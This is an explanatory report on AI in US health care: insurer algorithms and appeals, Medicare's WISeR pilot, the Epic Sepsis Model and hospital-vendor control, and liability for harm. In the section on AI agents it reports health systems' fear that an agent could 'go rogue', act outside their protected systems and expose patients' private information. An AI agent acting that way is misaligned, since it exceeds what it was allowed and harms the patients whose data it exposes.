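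Appeal is the only one of the four abilities that patients of US insurers can count on, and the people who need it often have trouble using it. A patient recovering from surgery in a nursing facility may have two days to appeal a decision whose reasoning she has not seen. Potter cites federal investigators who found that about 95% of appealed refusals of skilled nursing stays ended in approval, and 97% where naviHealth had handled the request. Those results are a good reason to send every such refusal to an outside reviewer automatically.

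### Rules on insurers' algorithms

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 1, 2025, regulates the algorithm directly. Insurers may use AI when reviewing whether care is medically necessary, but the software must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, not only group data. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, not the software, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. State regulators may inspect the tools. The law requires part of what the American Medical Association's June 2026 policies request.

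The law lets software approve a request by itself but not refuse one. That protects patients from wrongful refusals, the error they fear most, and leaves the insurer to pay for overgenerous approvals. But the law has two gaps. A licensed professional can satisfy it by hurriedly signing a refusal. And a tool that only suggests a review date arguably doesn't deny or delay anything, so the process in the UnitedHealth filing might comply.

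Federal law also limits the California law's reach, because state rules of this kind generally cannot bind Medicare Advantage plans or the plans that large employers fund themselves. The law would not have helped Mr Lokken even if he had lived in California. Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances. In February 2024, Medicare officials told insurers that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending payment.

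### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, seldom required approval before treatment. In January 2026, a six-year pilot called WISeR introduced prior approval in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington for more than a dozen treatments, including spinal injections for pain and skin substitutes for wounds. A private company in each state uses AI to review the requests. According to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026), Medicare pays the companies a share of the savings from refused claims and penalises them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates. Because so few patients appeal, the penalties may do little to offset the incentive to refuse.

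The government has a financial reason to check these treatments. Skin substitutes cost traditional Medicare $10.3 billion in 2024, and the average price per service rose from about $2,300 to $21,200 in five years, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Officials say only licensed clinicians may recommend non-payment, so AI does not make the final decision.

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first results in *JAMA* on October 26, 2026. They compared the change in use of the targeted services between 2024–2025 and the first half of 2026 in the six states with the change everywhere else. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid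 public backlash* puts the overall fall at about 20%, but HealthDay's numbers imply about 16%.

Neprash said they cannot yet tell whether the care patients did not receive was wasteful or necessary. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of having to ask for approval. Some doctors may have stopped asking, and some patients gave up. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, spent ten hours driving to get one injection that used to take a single trip. He didn't go back when the clinic wanted him to return a third time to fill out a form.

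In Texas, officials estimated that reviewers approved only 62% of requests at the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Cohere Health, the company that handles reviews there, says its technology only automates approvals. Both can be true if the software approves the easy cases and people refuse or return the rest. Patients whose requests go to people still wait longer because of how the software sorted them. Doctors may treat a patient without making a request first, but the same company can then refuse the claim and leave the patient with the bill.

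Medicare ordered Virtix Health, its contractor for Washington state, to submit a plan for correcting its missed deadlines, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for and obtained records showing that officials had demanded explanations or corrections from at least four of the six companies within three months. Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May that Medicare should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it. Although a public body set the programme's rules, patients had no say until the refusals began.

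### Which decisions patients will let AI make

Surveys suggest that whether people want AI used in their care depends on the task. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 US adults, about 65% said they would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening, 31% would want it to help decide how much pain medicine they received after surgery, and about 20% would want a chatbot for mental health support. This order roughly matches the strength of the evidence for AI, which is best for reading images. But the survey took place within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and people who have since used such tools may answer differently.

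Researchers have also tested how people react when told that AI was involved in medical advice. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people the same medical advice with different labels. When the label mentioned AI, even alongside a doctor, readers rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic and were less willing to follow it. Cavalier and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect among 1,455 patients of Duke University's health system who read replies to patients' messages. They slightly preferred AI-drafted replies to those clinicians had written, but naming AI as the author lowered their satisfaction by 0.13 points on a five-point scale. More than three-quarters were satisfied either way.

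Both experiments used imagined situations, so they don't show whether patients skip treatment or change doctors after learning about AI. They do suggest that a clinic loses a little trust by telling patients it uses AI, while a clinic that says nothing loses trust only if patients find out. This is a reason to require disclosure by law, since honest clinics would otherwise be at a disadvantage. The experiments also did not cover insurers' software, which patients learn about, if at all, when they are refused coverage.

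### Who gains access, and who loses the person

Supporters of AI in medicine expect it to bring care to people who now go without. Igoumenidis and Velonaki accept that it can make personalised care cheaper and easier to obtain, but they add that reported savings are often overstated, according to reviews that count the cost of installing and maintaining the software. The young people with diabetes who had their eyes examined at an ordinary clinic visit are a clear example of better access, since most of those given a referral instead never had the examination.

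A service can add to care or replace it, depending on whether the health system keeps its clinicians. Suppose the rural county where the 52-year-old now lives has one practice, and her insurer offers renewals by software. If the practice keeps its hours, she gets her tablets sooner and can still see a doctor. If the insurer stops paying for the practice because the software is available, she still gets her tablets but loses her local doctor, and has to drive a long way to use her right to ask for a person. Patients in cities, or with money, would still have both the software and a doctor.

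Patients who can pay more can already partly avoid insurers' algorithms. Mary Langley, a 70-year-old in Oklahoma whom HPPR interviewed, pays more for traditional Medicare because she didn't want to be "at the mercy of private insurance companies". When WISeR came to Oklahoma, she brought her shoulder replacement forward. A neighbour who could afford only Medicare Advantage would have had insurers reviewing her care all along.

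There is little data on how many patients now have software as their only source of care. Health systems could collect it cheaply by recording how long patients wait after asking for a person and how many give up. In Utah's renewal pilot, the software referred 28% of requests to a doctor, so the state could already measure this in those patients.

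## Who controls the system inside a hospital: the hospital or the vendor?

A hospital must understand its software to explain to a patient how it affected her care, and must have the power to change the software to correct a fault. Hospitals and vendors each hold part of this knowledge and power, and how much each holds changes over a product's life. The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented example.

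Epic Systems' sepsis model runs inside the electronic health records the company sells. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient in the emergency department or on a ward a score from 0 to 100, and it alerts staff when a score crosses a threshold. Epic released version 1 in 2018 and version 2 in 2022. The hospital and the vendor usually divide control of such a tool as follows.

| Stage | Who has the information | Who has the power |
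|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The vendor, which built and tested the model | The hospital can decline to buy |
| Local testing | The hospital, if it runs a test | The hospital |
| Settings | The hospital, if it has tested | The hospital, often starting from a value the vendor suggests |
| Updates | The vendor | The vendor writes them, and the hospital can sometimes refuse them |
| Monitoring | The hospital sees its patients, and the vendor sees what customers report | Both, if they cooperate |
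| Withdrawal | The hospital | The hospital, or a vendor that retires the product |

### Buying the tool

Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of US hospitals said they used predictive models, and 79% of those used models from the company that supplies their electronic health records. Using one company for both saves a hospital from connecting two companies' systems, but the hospital may never compare the model with a rival's.

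Before a hospital signs a contract, the vendor knows far more about the system than the hospital does. Epic developed version 1 of its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 for telling patients with sepsis from those without it. Outside researchers complained that the model was opaque. Epic replied that its customers had "complete transparency", according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Both claims could be true if Epic shows customers information that it doesn't publish, but a hospital would then struggle to get an independent opinion beforehand.

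The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit with some 3,000 members, including health systems and technology companies, has tried to give buyers more information. It offers a model card, a standard summary on which vendors disclose as much as they can without giving away intellectual property. It also planned a network of laboratories with no commercial ties to the vendors whose products they tested, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024). CHAI has since dropped the plan, and its chief executive, Brian Anderson, now calls it a mistake, Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports. The coalition has also lost federal support. A deputy secretary of the US health department called it a potential "cartel" that could pressure start-ups into joining, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration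 seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*.

Federal rules for certified health records require some transparency about predictive tools, but the office that wrote them proposed in December 2025 to remove much of the requirement. Most buyers therefore depend on the vendor's figures and whatever tests they can run themselves.

### Why the FDA did not check it first

Epic's tool did not have to undergo FDA review before hospitals used it, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* points out. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's current reading of the 21st Century Cures Act, which exempts some decision support from device rules. Software qualifies only if it meets four criteria:

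- it does not analyse medical images or continuous signals;
- it works from medical information, such as test results and diagnoses;
- it gives recommendations to a health professional;
- the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation.

The FDA had not yet issued its final guidance when Epic released version 1. The guidance, issued in September 2022, listed tools that predict sepsis among those the agency should regulate as devices, according to TechTarget's *FDA Releases Guidance on AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Tools*. The FDA reasons that a clinician in an emergency is unlikely to have time to review why the software raised an alert, so the software fails the fourth criterion, even though a score calculated from a patient's chart might seem to meet all four. The agency reissued the guidance in January 2026 and loosened it for some software, but CITI Program,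 a training provider, still lists sepsis alerts among the functions that remain devices.

This reading is contested, and the guidance is not binding. A letter to the FDA's commissioner, published by the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee, argued that Congress had exempted software that supplements a clinician's decisions without directing them.

Hospitals also had little reason to fear enforcement. *Strengthening the use of artificial intelligence within healthcare delivery organizations* (2024) found that sepsis software was in broad, routine use when no commercial product had FDA clearance. It also found no public record of the FDA acting against a hospital for using an uncleared tool, or of a hospital switching one off over compliance concerns.

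The first sepsis prediction tool that the FDA authorised, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, uses 22 measurements to estimate the risk of sepsis within 24 hours, according to MedTech Dive. In May 2026 Bayesian Health became the first company to win clearance for a system that monitors patients for sepsis continuously. Its founder told MedCity News (2026) that the company had spent years working with the FDA to agree on definitions of sepsis, validate the model in different hospitals and assess missed cases and alert fatigue. This is the company's own account, but a hospital that buys a cleared product at least knows that the FDA has examined the evidence.

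### Testing it on the hospital's own patients

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested version 1 after their own hospital had begun using it. This was the study in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which supported the research.

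Epic objected that the model was meant to find cases that are hard to recognise, and that it would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might have missed. The study's figures imply about one such patient for every 38 alerts. A hospital might think that worthwhile if each alert takes a nurse two minutes to answer, but it also has to consider how the other 37 alerts, which give her no new information, affect her attention.

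Epic's own accuracy figures were higher partly because the company had defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to Medicare's and discarded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

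Another hospital's test of a model is a poor substitute for a hospital's own. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of version 1 of Epic's sepsis model and found a score of 0.65, but results differed greatly between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

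#### How version 2 did

Epic rebuilt the model with a different statistical method and let each customer tune it on past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 visits at four health systems that had tuned it. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers calculated the threshold each would need to catch 60% of its sepsis cases.

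| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | One academic centre | One academic centre | Six academic and community hospitals | One safety-net hospital |
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Telling sepsis from no sepsis (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
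| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 2 beat version 1 on every measure at all four systems. It also flagged patients a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. At Michigan, about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis, similar to the 2021 study, but the model now caught 60% of cases instead of 33%. The comparison is loose because the two studies defined and selected cases differently.

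The last row of the table makes the 60% figure less impressive. Version 2 gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until the laboratory has returned a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, 30 of every 100 sepsis patients were excluded for this reason, and the model caught about 42 of the other 70. Clinicians had probably recognised sepsis in many of the 30 without the model. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

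#### One model, two verdicts

The result also depends on how the hospital scores the test. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. The software ran silently, so its alerts could not change how staff behaved.

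The researchers first evaluated the model using each patient's highest score. For patients who developed sepsis, they counted only scores from the eight hours before onset. The model scored 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. They then checked, hour by hour, whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within the next eight hours. On the same patients, the model scored 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. The hour-by-hour method is closer to a nurse's experience, since she has to answer each alert without knowing how the stay will end. A vendor could therefore advertise the 0.86 honestly even if a ward had good reason to complain about false alerts.

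Many hospitals use predictive models without checking them on local data. In the survey that Nong and colleagues analysed, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test, so patients at poorer hospitals more often depend on models that nobody has tested on local patients. The hospitals reported their own testing, and their answers do not show how thorough it was.

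### Choosing the settings

Vendors can fairly reply that customers control some of the most important settings. The Michigan researchers had used a threshold of 6 for version 1, within Epic's recommended range. Epic answered that a threshold this low suits a rapid-response team that wants to cast a wide net, and that nurses and attending physicians should have a higher one. The company said that "Each health system needs to set thresholds" to balance missed cases against false alarms.

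The hospital has this power, but it needs local data to use it well. Epic suggested a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of version 2. According to the table above, that threshold would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan, which would need a threshold of 14 to reach 60%. At the other three systems, 25 would catch more than 60% but cause extra false alarms. A hospital that kept the suggested value without testing it would let Epic decide how many septic patients its staff overlook.

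Hospitals also choose how long to mute an alert after a clinician has seen it. Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts, which substantially cut the total number of alerts in their simulation. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting for eight hours reduced the model's hour-by-hour score to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early in their stay, and that muting then hides the alert that would have come in time. Their model was untuned and their study has not been peer reviewed, but hospitals that mute alerts have good reason to measure the effect.

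A hospital is made up of several parties. An IT committee may set the alert threshold and an executive the budget, while a night nurse who had no part in either decision handles the alerts. The American Medical Association recommends that executives, advisory committees and individual specialties share the governance of AI, according to *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable* (Justice, 2025). Unless the specialties have a real say, a hospital can control the vendor's product while leaving its clinicians little influence over it.

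### What the contract says

Contracts between hospitals and software vendors are mostly confidential, so outsiders know them from a few reviews and from the standard terms that companies publish. In 2009, Koppel and Kreda described in *JAMA* the "hold harmless" clauses then common in health record contracts, which made hospitals and clinicians liable even when they had followed the vendor's instructions. Their review predates today's AI, and nobody has counted how often the same terms appear in current AI contracts.

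| Term | What it provides | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician decides | The output is information, and a professional makes the final decision | The vendor chooses the design, and the clinician answers for the result |
| Indemnification clause | One side, often the hospital, pays the other's losses from claims | A protected vendor has less financial reason to fix a known fault |
| Confidentiality | The hospital may not disclose certain things about the product | Other hospitals may not learn of a fault |
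| Right to change the service | The vendor may update or retire the software, with or without notice | The version that the hospital tested may disappear |

Courts do not always enforce clauses that shift liability, but a clause can still influence how the two sides behave long before anyone sues.

US law has weakened the confidentiality terms. Since 2020, federal rules under the Cures Act have barred vendors of certified health records software from restricting what customers say about its usability, its security and their experience with it. Vendors may still restrict disclosure of the parts that users do not see, which would arguably include a model's internal formula. The rules don't apply to a start-up that sells an AI tool but no certified records software.

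Updates work differently from one product to another. Epic did not force version 2 on its customers. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran version 1, according to Wong and colleagues. A hospital can therefore keep the version it knows, although in this case that is the weaker one.

A hospital that rents access to a language model over the internet has less choice. Anthropic, for example, has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, while Michigan alone collected four months of data for the study of version 2. Hospitals with enough bargaining power could ask for longer notice, a fixed version to test against and the right to publish the results, but a small rural hospital will probably have to sign the standard terms.

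### What the maker cannot see

Neither the hospital nor the vendor has all the information needed to monitor the system. The vendor knows how it built the model but cannot examine patients' records unless the hospital shares them. The hospital decides who receives the alerts, how quickly the laboratory returns a blood count and whether a nurse or a doctor responds, and each of these can change how many patients benefit. Once hospitals have tuned version 2, each also runs a slightly different model. For these reasons, a vendor cannot guarantee a particular accuracy everywhere.

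This argument supports dividing the work of monitoring, which hospitals and vendors seldom do well. Pew Charitable Trusts notes that no formal system tracked the safety of Epic's tool across sites, and that nobody had to report centrally if faulty AI led to poor care. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of AI in hospitals and found little use of continuous monitoring. Several US agencies each oversee part of this area, but none follows a product from purchase to withdrawal.

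Alerts also make monitoring harder by changing what the hospital measures. A doctor who receives an alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and many studies, including the study of version 2, use those orders to identify sepsis. The model can then look more accurate because clinicians acted on its alerts. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that the four systems recorded sepsis about as often as before.

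#### Duties of hospitals under EU law

Article 26 of the EU AI Act gives part of the monitoring to the deployer, usually the hospital. Once the postponed duties take effect, a hospital that uses a high-risk system will have to do more than assign competent people to oversee it. It must also:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
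- monitor the system and, if it may present a risk, stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities;
- report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first;
- keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months;
- tell its staff before they start working with the system.

For uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage, the hospital must also tell the people affected.

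These duties would address the gap in reporting that Pew describes, because the provider and a public authority would learn of a fault at one hospital. But the hospital has to monitor the system using the provider's instructions, so if those are vague, its monitoring will be too.

The Act may also discourage hospitals from adjusting software themselves. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's much heavier duties. Tuning that the maker planned and assessed in advance should not count as a substantial modification. If a hospital's own data scientists retrained the model in a way the maker had not foreseen, the hospital might become its legal provider. The rule makes sense, since a maker should not answer for changes it did not make, but it gives a cautious hospital a reason to leave a poorly performing model alone.

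### Switching it off

A hospital can usually stop using a tool at any time, but version 1 was still in use at more than 100 organisations four years after the Michigan study. Some may have tuned their thresholds and found the alerts useful. Others may have had no replacement and been reluctant to stop screening, because international guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis and US authorities judge hospitals on their sepsis care.

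Hospitals come to depend on a system through ordinary use. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently side by side, but could not because their hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients. A hospital in that position could try turning the alerts off on one ward to see what staff miss without them. Singh, the Michigan researcher, would prefer more open-source models, which hospitals could test easily and turn off if they proved useless.

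### The dispute over AI agents

The software discussed so far produces a number. The question of control is sharper for AI agents because they also act. At a Newsweek event in October 2026, Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI described "a standoff" between many health systems and the companies that build the most advanced AI models over "who's going to be responsible and control the agents".

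In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Anderson said that health systems are deeply concerned about using agents for high-risk tasks, fearing that an agent could "go rogue", act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information. He added that in most US states the health care provider is liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. He saw a possible change in Utah, which was considering shared liability and where Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance.

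Anderson speaks to many hospitals, but he named no laboratory, hospital or draft contract. The article also includes no reply from the laboratories. The fear about data has some independent support. Healthcare Dive reports that the coalition has brought together nearly 100 leaders from hospitals, insurers and industry to write guidance on cyber risks, partly in response to Anthropic's release of its Mythos and Fable models.

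The AI companies' published terms leave most of the responsibility with the customer. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review output in high-risk fields such as health care, though the company said this applies to consumer-facing products and not to dealings between businesses. Both companies' standard commercial terms make the customer responsible for judging whether the output suits its purpose. Both offer to indemnify customers against intellectual-property claims, which would not help a hospital whose patient was injured. Large health systems may negotiate better terms privately.

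AI laboratories have offered hospitals more control over data. OpenAI's healthcare product, launched in January 2026, comes with audit logs and encryption keys that the customer can manage. A hospital can use the logs to reconstruct what staff asked and what the software answered, but not to learn why the model gave those answers.

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, offer a theory of why the two sides are stuck. They argue that an agent can easily move a task to an outside company, but the customer remains responsible for providing evidence, signing off and defending the result. They predict that organisations will hand over work that is easy to check and for which a contract can transfer responsibility, and will keep control of the rest. On this theory, a hospital would let an outside agent extract dates from referral letters but would keep the review and signature for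 a sepsis diagnosis. The theory is untested, and a hospital short of staff might hand over the diagnosis as well.

Hydari and Muzaffar also warn of "rule debt", which builds up when an organisation's rules move out of its managed systems and into informal instructions to an agent. If a ward manager tells an agent in plain English to page the doctor only about patients who "look unstable", that sentence replaces the sepsis threshold but has no owner, test record or history of changes. A hospital can look up its sepsis threshold in Epic's settings, but it would have to search its staff's prompts to find every rule they had given an agent.

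## Who answers for harm?

Hospitals and vendors use contracts to settle which of them pays the other when software injures someone, but the patient doesn't sign them. To get compensation, she has to find a person or company that is legally responsible and prove her case against them.

Suppose the 52-year-old with high blood pressure goes to an emergency department with nausea and an ache in her jaw. A nurse enters her symptoms and vital signs, and a triage tool suggests level 4 on the five-level scale that most US emergency departments use, where level 1 means immediate care. The nurse accepts the suggestion. Four hours later a doctor sees her, orders an electrocardiogram (ECG) and finds that she is having a heart attack. She survives with heart failure, meaning her heart no longer pumps as well as it should.

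| Whom she could sue | What she must prove | What the software makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse or doctor, for negligence | Care below that of a reasonable clinician, which caused her injury | Showing that it was unreasonable to accept the suggestion |
| The hospital, for negligence | An employee's negligence, or the hospital's own carelessness in choosing, testing or running the tool | Showing that the hospital should have found the fault |
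| The maker, for a defective product | A defect that caused her injury | Showing that software is a product and that one miss reveals a defect |

### Negligence by the clinician

The patient has a reasonable initial case against the nurse. US cardiology guidelines call for an ECG within ten minutes of arrival when a patient may be having a heart attack. An expert witness could testify that jaw pain and nausea in a woman with high blood pressure were enough to warrant an ECG. The nurse would answer that she followed a tool her hospital had bought for this purpose.

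AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports a legal analysis of eight scenarios, which concluded that doctors face liability only if they depart from the standard of care. If nurses are judged the same way and a reasonable colleague would have ordered the ECG anyway, the software's suggestion does not excuse this nurse. The lawyers reasoned from general principles because there was essentially no case law on medical AI.

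The attending doctor is harder to blame when a triage system misjudges a case, since he may not have known that the patient was in the waiting room. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that legal and medical experts have pointed to this kind of error, made without the doctor's knowledge.

The patient must also prove that the delay caused her heart failure, usually on the balance of probabilities. In a hypothetical example, 10 of every 100 such patients develop heart failure after prompt treatment and 25 of every 100 after a four-hour wait. The wait then accounts for 15 of the 25 cases, or 60%, and she can win. If only 18 of every 100 develop it after the wait, the wait accounts for 8 of the 18, or 44%, and she loses although the delay nearly doubled her risk. Some US states soften this rule by compensating patients for a lost chance of a better outcome.

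When software is involved, the patient also has to show what the nurse would have done without it. The nurse has a reason to testify that she relied on the tool, and the maker has a reason to argue that she would have chosen level 4 anyway. The patient can lose against the maker if the jury believes the maker, and against the nurse if the jury thinks her reliance was reasonable.

### Negligence by the hospital

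A hospital normally answers for the negligence of its employees, so the patient can sue it for what the nurse did. The patient can also claim that the hospital itself was careless, for example because it set the threshold for "urgent" too high or never tested the tool on its own patients.

A negligence claim against a hospital needs a standard for what a careful hospital does. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued recommendations on using AI in medical care. A lawyer could argue that a reasonable hospital would have followed them. But individual hospitals bear most of the burden of complying, and Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School notes in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) that some cannot afford to evaluate and monitor their software. A court would have to decide whether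 a small rural hospital was negligent for skipping tests that a university hospital can pay for.

Cohen also points out that federal regulators never review the vast majority of medical AI and that its results can differ greatly from one hospital system to another. Good results elsewhere are therefore a weak defence for a hospital that did not check its own. Many hospitals have not checked, so this claim could apply to many of them.

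Evidence in court can still favor a hospital that never tested its tool over one that did. The hospital that tested may have a report showing that the tool missed 3% of heart attacks, which a lawyer can read aloud to the jury. State laws that keep internal quality reviews confidential reduce this problem, but they can also keep the report from the patient.

### Product liability of the maker

A patient who brings a product liability claim must prove that the product was defective, but she doesn't always have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts developed these rules for physical goods, and whether software counts as a product is unsettled.

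According to *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026), courts in England and Wales have held that software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. A legal taskforce that consulted on this in 2026 thought the Act would cover AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge, but essentially not standalone AI. On that view, the triage tool would fall outside the Act if the hospital bought it as software, but might be covered if it came built into a monitor. The taskforce saw some advantage in relying on negligence, which lets a court decide case by case who owed the patient a duty and what standard they had to meet. The Law Commission plans to review product liability law.

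US courts are divided. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed where they concerned its design. The case was not about medicine, and the parties agreed to settle before a jury heard it. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

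Even where software counts as a product, one missed heart attack doesn't prove a defect. Suppose nurses working alone would rank 40 of every 1,000 heart attacks as non-urgent, and the tool ranks only 20 that way. The maker can correctly say that its product is safer on average than the care it replaced. In many states, the patient would have to show that a better design was available, such as training on more records of women with unusual symptoms. If the problem was the threshold, the maker will point out that the hospital chose it.

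She needs the maker's records to show any of this, and a court may let the maker withhold the most useful ones, as in the UnitedHealth case. An expert who can't examine the model may still be able to test it by entering data for thousands of invented patients, if the version used that night still exists.

### What the Alabama court decided

Few appeal courts have ruled on anything like this. The Alabama Supreme Court did so on May 26, 2023, in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (SC-2022-0847). FindLaw reproduces the opinion.

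Josh Sampson was 29 when he visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of an inherited heart defect the previous December, and the family wanted to know who else had it. The clinic licensed a screening programme from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff ran the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into software. The software was simpler than a model that learns from data. It followed fixed protocols to mark each result "normal" or "abnormal".

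The report marked Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner reviewed the report with him and essentially told him he was healthy. He died 17 days later from an abnormal heart rhythm caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died, according to a footnote in Justia's copy of *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*.

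Sampson's widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial, but the Supreme Court reversed half of that ruling.

| Theory | Against whom | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The clinic and its doctors | Revived | They had never asked the trial court to rule on it |
| Fraud in advertising | HeartWise | Revived | A jury could find that its website helped persuade Sampson to go |
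| Fraud in advertising | The clinic | Rejected | He saw its sign and brochures only after he had arrived for his appointment |
| Negligence | HeartWise | Rejected | Several reasons, given below |

Bettelheim writes that the developer wasn't held liable "because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors", which is part of the explanation. The agreement did leave final authority over patient care to the clinic, and the judges held that interpreting scans and referring patients were the doctors' job. But the judges also identified two mistakes that would have been HeartWise's responsibility, entering the data wrongly and using inaccurate protocols, and the widow had neither alleged nor offered evidence of either. She argued on appeal that HeartWise had designed the programme badly, but she had not put that in her complaint. Her own cardiologist testified that the programme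 was built for people in their fifties and that he was criticising the clinic, not HeartWise, for using it on a man of 29.

The claim about HeartWise's advertising survived, so the decision left open whether the company was liable. The court sent the case back to the trial court, and there appears to be no published ruling since.

The ruling is therefore less useful to software makers than a short summary suggests. A patient who pleaded from the start that the triage tool's protocol or design was faulty, and who found an expert to support the claim, would not have the same gaps in her case. The licensing argument would also be weaker for autonomous clinical AI, since no doctor would interpret the output before it took effect.

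The judges added that the widow's complaints were about medical care, which Alabama's malpractice statute governs. She had conceded that the statute did not cover HeartWise because the company was not a health care provider. This reasoning should worry patients more, because under it a company could sell software that in effect diagnoses patients and still be outside the law on negligent diagnosis.

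### What doctors, hospitals and device makers want

Legislators have mostly left these questions to the courts. A World Health Organization survey of its European region, released in November 2025, found that only four countries had standards on who is responsible when an AI system makes an error (Becker's Hospital Review, *AI liability*). Legal uncertainty was the leading barrier to adopting AI there. Liability also concerns US physicians. In an American Medical Association survey, clear liability frameworks ranked highest among the regulatory actions they considered essential to trusting AI (AMA, 2026).

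The association's position has become more ambitious. In 2023 it wanted doctors' liability for AI to be limited and to follow existing malpractice law, according to HIT Consultant (2023). Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the association, argued in an interview with TechNation that putting all the liability on the end user was misguided when the developer, the vendor or the buyer was often better placed to prevent the problem.

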